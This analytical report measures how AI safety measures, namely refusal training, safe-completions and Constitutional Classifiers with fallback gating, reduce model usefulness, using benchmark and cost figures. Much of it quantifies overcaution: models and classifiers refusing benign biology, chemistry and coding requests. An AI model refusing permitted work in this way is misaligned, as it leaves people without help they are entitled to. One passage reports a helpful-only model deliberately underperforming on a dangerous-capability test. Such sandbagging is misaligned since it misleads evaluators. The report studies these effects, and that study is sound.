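Results in specialised biology are very different. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests and gave each request five times to each of 19 models. The requests within a set differ only in their target. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein, or a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous agents. They label these targets benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively. They also wrote 15 separate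 requests that any careful model should refuse.

| Model | Benign, refused | Dual-use, refused | Clearly harmful, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

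The benign requests involve ordinary protein engineering with human targets, which is adjacent to the restricted domain, so refusing them is an unintended loss of usefulness. Grok 4.20 refuses nearly all the clearly harmful requests and still answers 97% of the benign ones. Mistral Large 3 also answers the benign requests, but only because it refuses almost nothing.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses both kinds of request at the same rate scores 0. Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 0.79. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.67, but Opus 4.7 scores 0.23 because it refused many more benign requests and its dual-use refusal rate could not rise any further.

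This measure counts refusing the dual-use requests as correct, although they are framed as legitimate research. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.13. When the 15 clearly harmful requests replace the dual-use ones, its score rises to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. The harmful requests differ from the benign ones in more than their target, so this isn't a matched comparison. But the increase shows that part of what looks like poor judgement may be a developer's decision to allow research on dangerous proteins.

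Refusals also depended on the kind of task. With ordinary human targets, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. GPT-5.5 showed a different pattern, refusing 97% of requests to write bioinformatics scripts across all targets. Weidener and colleagues had included that task as a control because they expected almost no refusals.

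Refusal training does not explain all of this. On the 15 clearly harmful requests, every Claude refusal came back as a block from Anthropic's infrastructure, and in the main test nearly all Claude refusals carried the same policy reason. A separate classifier may therefore account for much of the Claude figures, including the jump between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Across all 19 models, 20% of responses to benign requests were refusals, and another 18% left out part of the task, hedged heavily or answered a different question. A test that records only whether the model refused would count most of that 18% as successes.

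Even a low refusal rate can leave many long automated projects unfinished, because one refusal can stop everything that follows. If a model refuses 5% of steps at random and each refusal ends the task, it will finish only about 60% of ten-step tasks, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Models also differ in which requests they refuse on other biology tests. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at a task about evading the safety checks on orders of synthetic DNA. The two Claude models also refused more than half the attempts at designing DNA fragments, but neither refused to program a laboratory robot. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on biology requests. All 52 refused the same ten prompts under a looser threshold for counting a refusal, but only four prompts under the strictest threshold.

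### Grading the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training trains a model to sort requests into safe and unsafe. That is difficult when the same answer could help both a student and an attacker. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 received two requests for the same electrical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

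For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this approach with safe-completions, which grade the answer. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

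Invented scores for a dual-use question about a virus show why the model learns to give a general explanation. A complete laboratory protocol might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the protocol might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy now prohibits answers that would meaningfully help someone cause harm, but allows broader overviews.

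Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two models similar to o4-mini, with the same design, the same data outside safety, and the same amount of safety training. One learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They then tested both on about 9,000 sensitive requests from real ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 4.

The safe-completion model was slightly more helpful than the refusal model on benign and dual-use requests, and scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones. It was also safer on dual-use requests. On 620 requests related to biological risk, it was about as safe as the refusal model and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests without knowing which model wrote them. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the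 time and the refusal model 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

Some of that gain comes from better refusals. A flat refusal scores 1, a response with general safety advice scores 2, and one that suggests useful alternatives scores up to 3. Better refusals must explain much of the improvement on malicious requests, since neither model should fulfil those. But a polite explanation of why the model left out a specific concentration doesn't help a virologist who needs it. The helpfulness averages include only safe answers, so each model's average covers a somewhat different set of answers.

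The experiment used only safety-related requests. It shows that a developer can reduce the performance lost to refusal training in and around the restricted domains, but it didn't test whether either model became worse at mathematics. The requests included some about cybersecurity, but the results combine those with other kinds of wrongdoing, so they don't show how much the method helps with ordinary defensive security work.

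Researchers have since tried to make refusals more useful while keeping them firm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations during generation so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Helpful-only models as a matched pair

A test of refusal training requires a helpful-only model. Large developers often already have one, because they can't properly test a model for dangerous abilities if it refuses to answer.

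Anthropic made a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 and used it for expert testing and for automated tests on known biological weapons. In the model's system card, Anthropic says it "did not directly compare performance" between this version and the final one. It expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training, so a comparison would have mixed the effect of refusal training with the effects of later training.

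Anthropic did compare how the two versions behave, using an AI investigator that ran about 1,450 investigations of each to look for deception, sabotage and similar conduct. Few safety-related behaviours changed much. The largest differences were in the model's apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views, because the helpful-only version would say that a request was inappropriate and then carry it out. This is some evidence that removing refusals left the rest of the model's character mostly intact, but the comparison did not test ability.

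The helpful-only version's occasional reluctance on dangerous tasks would also complicate a comparison. Anthropic used another model to screen 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, and researchers read the nine that looked most suspicious. In two, the helpful-only model chose not to try very hard to evade DNA screening. In six, it considered refusing but went ahead. Anthropic thinks the effect on its results was small. Any such effect lowers the helpful-only score, which makes refusal training seem to reduce performance less than it does.

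The most useful comparison would take both versions from the same point in training, test them on law, mathematics, immunology and ordinary programming, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. A tester could also use OpenAI's switch for GPT-6 Astra's more cautious refusal boundary to measure how much the extra caution reduces performance in use. That test wouldn't reveal any damage from training the second boundary into the weights, since both settings would share that damage.

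### Holding back one skill during training

A developer can also try to make a model less capable in one domain during its main training, so that the model could do less harm if its refusals failed. Anthropic experimented with this for cybersecurity in Claude Opus 4.7. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the model a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the two models similar in cyber ability.

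A successful narrow restriction would produce better programming with no improvement in hacking. But the two models are not a matched pair, and the announcement gives no figures for the experiment's effect.

A milder approach is to leave out cybersecurity training. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company had taken the same approach with Opus 4.8. Opus 5's cybersecurity skills still improved greatly in tests with the safeguards off.

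| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model made any progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic attributes the gains to general improvements in the model. If that is right, developers who want a model to get better at programming but not at hacking will have to actively suppress its hacking ability, which is more likely to weaken its other abilities than leaving out some training would be.

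In the same results, Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which defenders need to do every day, but much worse at turning them into working attacks. The two models differ in too many ways to say why, but the gap suggests that the two skills are partly separable. Training that suppressed a model's ability to develop attacks might therefore not have to make it worse at finding flaws.

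## Classifiers that block or reroute requests

Classifiers don't change the model's weights, so the loss in general performance depends on how many harmless requests they flag and what users get instead of the model's normal answer.

### From a written policy to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these systems. The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes subjects such as medicines, cooking and batteries, as well as crimes like phishing, because this classifier targets only chemical weapons.

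A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers that fit the items on both lists. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by disguising them with known tricks for getting around safeguards. It adds harmless text from contractors and trains a language model on all of it to tell permitted content from prohibited content. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples of permitted content, the classifiers became much worse at catching attacks.

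One classifier reads the request before the main model answers. Another estimates, after every token the main model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic also trained these classifiers to block attempts to set up a code or cipher, regardless of the hidden message's content, because attackers use ciphers to disguise requests. Someone inventing a cipher for a children's treasure hunt could therefore trigger a chemical weapons classifier, which would be a collateral loss in an unrelated domain.

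### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The table shows an invented classifier at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of harmless and dangerous requests each follow a bell curve.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
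|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85 | 15 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

At the middle threshold, the classifier is right about 95% of the dangerous requests and 99.9% of the harmless ones, yet 99% of its flags are false. This happens because dangerous requests are so rare. Let π be the share of requests that are dangerous, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then:

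share of flags that are correct = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

With π = 0.00001, t = 0.95 and f = 0.001, about 0.94% of flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000 with t unchanged.

Most users may never see a false flag, even if most flags are false, because 99.9% of harmless requests still get through at the middle threshold. But catching the last few dangerous requests produces many more false flags. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 900 false flags for each extra dangerous request caught, and moving from the middle to the low one adds 22,500. The second step is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous request does more than 22,500 times as much harm as flagging a harmless one. A developer may well believe this about biological weapons, but probably not about simple malware. A false flag usually does less harm if a weaker model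 answers the request than if the user gets no answer, so a developer with a good fallback model can set a lower threshold.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on a set of real multi-turn conversations.

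A developer can also reduce false positives by building a system that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences in a test of 844 records. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins, a difference within the margin of error, but only 6.6% of the benign sequences. These rates may include both classifier blocks and the models' own refusals.

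### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

Anthropic designed its early prototype for strength above all else, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site. An improved version with the same constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The version for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

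Of 1,000 chemistry queries from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model itself refused, about nine times the general increase. A language model had selected the queries for being about chemistry but hadn't checked whether they were harmless, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder, graduate-level test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced chemistry, because larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions at the same level of protection. The classifiers might therefore interrupt a research chemist's work every day but would rarely affect a school student.

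*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less computing power because it uses a two-stage check, like the one Anthropic uses for cybersecurity. The probe that screens all traffic adds very little computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. For a mid-sized open model, the paper's estimate is about 377,000 operations per token for such a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In Anthropic's system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which processes the question and answer together. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing power.

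| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the earlier design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the final system would add about 0.8%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, attributes to Anthropic an estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which fits this figure.

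The refusal rate improved less. On a like-for-like comparison it fell by about a third, from 0.073% with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design to 0.05%. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold drop, but the 2025 classifiers had a different constitution and different thresholds, and Sharma and colleagues counted the increase in refusals across conversations instead of the share of queries refused.

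The 0.05% counts every query the system would have refused, including those it was right to refuse. It is therefore an upper limit on false positives as a share of all traffic, although *Exstill* describes it as the share of harmless queries refused. Scientists probably face a higher rate than other users, since the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

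### OpenAI and Google

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first-stage classifier detects whether a conversation is about biology at all, while Anthropic's probe detects attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter also sends a student's homework question about cells to the slower check. That takes extra computing power but doesn't have to end in a refusal.

Google DeepMind has also described how it screens production traffic, according to *Exstill*. But most of the published rates come from Anthropic, so the three companies are hard to compare. Weidener and colleagues' protein-design test included GPT and Gemini models, but it counted a model's own refusals together with any blocks by a classifier.

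### Fable 5's deliberately broad gate

Constitutional Classifiers target a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, much more broadly. It sent almost all biology queries to Claude Opus 4.8, along with requests about offensive hacking and attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers).

Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer trusting a narrow classifier in biology. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. As an example, it cited work on a type of virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5, could predict better than specialised protein models how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus.

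Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. If a delay was the only alternative, the broad classifier did biologists little harm at first, because they would have had to use Opus 4.8 for biology anyway. This argument gets weaker the longer the broad classifier stays in place. It also doesn't apply to harmless requests in other subjects that the classifiers flagged by mistake.

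Anthropic said that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including correct ones, so it is an upper bound on the total disruption but not a false-positive rate. It is also a poor measure of the effect on any one profession. If 2% of sessions were about biology and every one fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the average.

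The complaints show that the restrictions affected some users more than others. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users said their sessions had stopped mid-task.

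The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a more extreme case. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of essentially every session in Claude Code, including one in which his only input was "hello!". This is a single user's report, and the cause is unclear. Something other than the greeting, such as stored memory, may have triggered the classifiers.

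The gate also appears to have made the model less useful to clinicians. When Anthropic revised the gate in August, it promised healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks and promised all users fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms and lab results.

### The August revision

For that revision, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution over several weeks, describing the permitted uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The classifier continued to restrict virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

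In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the drop in fallbacks for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September description is narrower and would be true even if fallbacks on a virologist's requests had not changed.

The revision combined a better classifier with a more permissive policy, and Anthropic did not say how much each contributed to the improvement. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but did not report how often it missed harm, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from accepting more risk.

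The same problem affects the cybersecurity figures. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from the policy change that allowed searches of source code for vulnerabilities, not from better classification. The safeguards still reroute requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's own systems) and exploit writing to an Opus model.

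Classifiers can also get broader as models improve. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. The new model's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

### Verified access

A classifier often can't determine from the text of a request why someone sent it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A drug developer's request to analyse such a toxin might look the same as an attacker's.

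Vetting users can help when the text of a request isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. In the formula above, vetting lowers π, the share of requests that are dangerous, so the developer can safely use a higher threshold or remove a classifier altogether.

Anthropic runs two programmes of this kind. Security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which covers Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, among other models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets biologists and drug developers use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1, which in September was available only to a set of US organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November.

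The life sciences programme loosens only the biology safeguards, so a verified biologist who writes laboratory software may still trigger the cyber classifiers. Verification also doesn't help people who don't apply or don't qualify, who could include students, independent researchers and small clinics.

### What the user sees

The same flag can look very different depending on where someone uses the model.

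| Where the request comes from | What happens after a flag | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps and Claude Code, by default | An Opus model answers | A notice, and the name of the model that answered |
| The same, with automatic switching turned off | The conversation pauses | A choice to edit the message or send it to a weaker model |
| API, by default | The request ends in a refusal | Usually a category, such as "bio" or "cyber" |
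| API, with fallback turned on | Another model answers, if one is available | The answering model's name, in the data returned to the developer |
| Cursor, another company's code editor | An Opus model answers | No notice in the editor |

The last row comes from a forum thread, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*. According to a reply there, the editor still showed the request as Fable 5, and users had to check their usage records to find the switch to Opus 4.8. A Cursor user could easily have taken a weaker answer from Opus 4.8 as a sign that Fable 5 was bad at programming.

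Anthropic warns app users who switch back to Fable 5 that their original message may trigger the classifiers again because it is still part of the conversation. Editing that message often helps. The Opus model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

The API returns the same stop reason, "refusal", for a classifier block and for the model's own refusal, but Anthropic says the category shows which classifier was responsible. One category covers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A prompt that asks the model to write out its private notes before answering can trigger that classifier on any subject, even tax law.

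If a classifier stops an answer partway through while the API is sending text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the partial answer, so one reply can contain text from two models. When the API sends the whole reply at once, the fallback model starts again without seeing the partial answer. Anthropic also notes that if the fallback model is overloaded, it doesn't attempt an answer and the user gets the refusal. A product's refusal rate could therefore rise at busy times even if its classifiers stayed the same.

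Telling users about a block can make it harder to block only the intended requests. In a statement that Willison published, Anthropic said it initially hid its safeguard on AI development requests because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

### Why session rates mislead for long tasks

False flags add up over a long task just as a model's own refusals do. A chat session may involve only a few calls to the model, but an agent repairing a large program may make hundreds. If each call has a probability q of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one in n calls is:

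1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1% and n = 300, this comes to about 26%, so a gate that makes a mistake once in a thousand calls would interrupt about a quarter of 300-call tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to session rates. Suppose 5% of ten-call sessions contain a fallback. A 300-call task is as long as 30 of those sessions, so at the same rate per call it has a 79% chance of a fallback. A software company can therefore learn almost nothing about its overnight jobs from the 5% figure, though the figure may be accurate for the average user.

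Fallback also lasts beyond the call that triggered it. If the weaker model always finishes the task after the first flag, it handles about 14% of all calls in the 300-call example, even though the classifier falsely flags only 0.1% of the calls it checks. The weaker model may also continue without the first model's reasoning, because the API removes reasoning that the new model can't read.

If the developer hasn't turned on fallback, the first flag may end the task. An agent that makes 300 calls has less than a 1% chance of a false flag only if the false-flag rate per call is below about one in 30,000.

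In practice, flags are probably correlated, because an agent sends much of the same material with every call, and a file that triggers the classifier once will probably do so again. For a given flag rate, this means that fewer tasks are interrupted, but those tasks are interrupted more often. In the extreme case, a 0.1% rate per call could mean that one task in a thousand gets a flag on every call and the rest get none. Famulare had a fallback in nearly every Claude Code session, which resembles this clustering. To measure the effect on agents, a developer would need to report the share of whole tasks that the classifiers interrupt, grouped by task length and subject.

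## The same model with and without classifiers

Claude Mythos and Claude Fable have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them is the most direct public way to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. If both take the same test with the same setup, any difference between their scores comes from the classifiers or from chance.

The version of Mythos that organisations use still has some classifiers. But in its June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes the Mythos 5 it tested as "without safeguards", so comparing it with Fable 5 measures how much all of Fable 5's classifiers together lower its performance. The comparison can't detect a loss in performance from refusal training, because both models would have the same loss.

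### The June scores

Only four of the 26 rows in the card's main results table give a score for both models. Two of these cover repairing real software, OSWorld-Verified tests desktop computer use, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work. The table below adds Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5's loss |
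|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 0.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 0.3 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the loss is too small to distinguish from chance. Each score averages five attempts at 500 problems, and random variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of up to 0.6 points. The true loss on these problems could therefore be zero or a little over one point, but probably not three.

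How much a fallback lowers the score depends on how far the weaker model trails the stronger one. Suppose a fifth of typical tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, and it did as well on them as it would have done alone. Fable 5 would lose 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by 11.1 points, but only 0.3 points on OSWorld-Verified, where the gap is 1.6. The SWE-bench Pro result therefore suggests that the classifiers seldom interrupted software repair. We can infer almost nothing from the OSWorld-Verified result about how often they interrupted computer use, because the two models are nearly equal at it.

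### Why Terminal-Bench fell by more than expected

Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times, for 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93, a safety refusal handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If the flagged tasks were typical and fallback was clean, Fable 5's expected score would be:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Opus 4.8's lower average accounts for 1.1 points of the loss relative to Mythos 5, leaving 2.6 points unexplained. Opus 4.8 took over about a fifth of the trials, but Fable 5 lost 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

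Since the classifiers can only affect the trials they interrupt, the whole 3.7-point loss has to come from those trials. Leaving chance aside, the interrupted trials scored about 18 points (3.7 / 0.209) lower than Mythos 5 would have scored on them.

One possible reason is that the classifiers flagged tasks on which Mythos 5 is unusually far ahead. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain the result, because falling back to Opus 4.8 doesn't lower the score on a task that both models fail. The two models' scores would have to differ by about 18 points on the flagged fifth of trials and by only 2 points on the rest. A gap that large is plausible for work that resembles hacking, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits.

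Task length could have the same effect. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, says that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. Longer tasks also give the classifiers more chances to make a mistake, so the classifiers may interrupt the model most often on the tasks where its lead is largest.

Another possibility is that the handover itself lowers scores. Opus 4.8 takes over files it did not write and a half-finished plan, possibly without the reasoning behind it, after Fable 5 has used some of the time limit. If the flagged tasks were typical, the interrupted trials scored about 70%, roughly 12 points below Opus 4.8's score when it does the whole task itself. But a handover could also help, because Opus 4.8 might start from good work by a stronger model.

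Chance could also explain much of the loss. The full 3.7-point loss is only 16 or 17 trials, or little more than three tasks failed on all five attempts. Random variation between attempts could give the unexplained 2.6 points a standard error of up to 2.1. The true standard error is probably lower, because models tend to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Even so, if the classifiers flag the same tasks on each attempt, the result depends on only about 19 tasks.

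The first explanation seems the most likely to explain a large part of the gap, because classifiers don't trigger on tasks at random. Anthropic could check this with results it already has by comparing Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on only the tasks where Fable 5 fell back. If Opus 4.8 working alone trails Mythos 5 by about 18 points on those tasks, the choice of tasks explains the loss. If it trails by only about 5, the handover or chance must explain most of the loss.

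### The tests without a pair

Of the other 22 rows in the June table, 15 give a score only for Mythos 5 and seven only for Fable 5. The Legal Agent Benchmark scores, 16.9% for Mythos 5 and 13.3% for Fable 5, aren't comparable because Mythos 5 was tested on the public set of tasks and Fable 5 on a private set held by Harvey, a legal AI company. The difference between the scores is therefore not evidence that the classifiers harm legal work.

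The June card gives no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench because the cyber classifiers block the benchmark's core task, rebuilding compiled programs. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on the benchmark. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%. If every task fell back cleanly to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would therefore score about five points lower than Mythos 5.

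In September, Anthropic published ProgramBench scores for Fable 5 (86.3%) and the newer Fable 5.1 (87.6%), but without a fallback rate. These scores also count only the checks that the original program passed, so they are not comparable with the June scores for Mythos 5.

The missing pairs matter most in medicine and biology, where the June classifiers were broadest. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, Mythos 5 scored 66.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9%. With clean fallback, Fable 5 would lose about 9 points if every question fell back, and about 2 points if a fifth did and those questions were typical of the test. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a biology research test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions, so Fable 5 probably lost most of that lead.

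Three of the four published pairs cover work that the classifiers were unlikely to block. They are good evidence that the classifiers did little harm to performance on ordinary programming, but they don't show how the classifiers would affect a doctor's or a biologist's use of the model.

### What outside testers could measure

Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public in June, though a few outside organisations tested it. The independent results below cover only Fable 5. They show how often it fell back and how much its score depended on how those cases were treated.

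Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. It counted Opus 4.8's answers in the result, and the combination came first with a score of 64.9, about 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. With a lead that small, clean fallback on 8% of typical tasks would lower the score by no more than about 0.3 points. The loss could be larger if Fable 5's advantage is concentrated in science, where most of the fallbacks occurred.

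Artificial Analysis also ran Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%, six points below the 59.0% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 without tools. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% in Anthropic's own test, so having it answer 9% of typical questions in place of Mythos 5 would lower the score by only about 0.8 points. Differences between the two companies' test setups probably account for most of the remaining gap.

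Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, which put it in second place. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same questions in Anthropic's tests. If Fable 5 was about that accurate on the questions that reached it, the classifiers must have stopped roughly 41% of them, and Opus 4.8 must have answered about 92% of those correctly.

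The classifiers intervened about twice as often on GPQA as on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but a user with fallback turned on would have lost only about a point on GPQA. GPQA is easy for both models, so the weaker one is an adequate substitute. A company calling the model without fallback would have lost well over a third of its correct answers.

On Vals AI's overall index, the stricter rule lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.22 points, the amount Opus 4.8's answers had contributed. If Opus 4.8 got about 70% of the flagged tasks right, the classifiers flagged only about 0.3% of the index. A component with a fall as large as GPQA's would lower the index by more than 0.22 points even at a weight of 1%, so the index must contain very little work of that kind. The result is reassuring for the kinds of work in the index, but it provides almost no evidence about science.

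### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks whose outcomes a program or person can check. Its evaluators separated "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 completed alone, from those that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 partway through. They ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent tool.

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
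| Untouched | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | not reported | not reported |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | not reported |

The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but this doesn't fit the pass rates. If p is the share of diverted tasks, then:

22.0 = (1 − p) × 22.8 + p × 17.6

This gives p = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. Rounding in the three pass rates could put it anywhere between 13% and 17%, and a share of 35% would have produced an overall pass rate of 21.0%. The 35% may include refusals that did not lead to a diverted result, or the evaluators may have weighted the tasks differently when averaging them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which reports all these figures, doesn't explain the mismatch.

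The pass rates of 22.8 and 17.6 come from different tasks, so the difference of about five points doesn't measure how much the safeguards lowered performance on the tasks they interrupted. The classifiers flagged science tasks, which might be harder or easier than the others for reasons unrelated to fallback. A fair comparison would run the same diverted tasks with the classifiers on and off.

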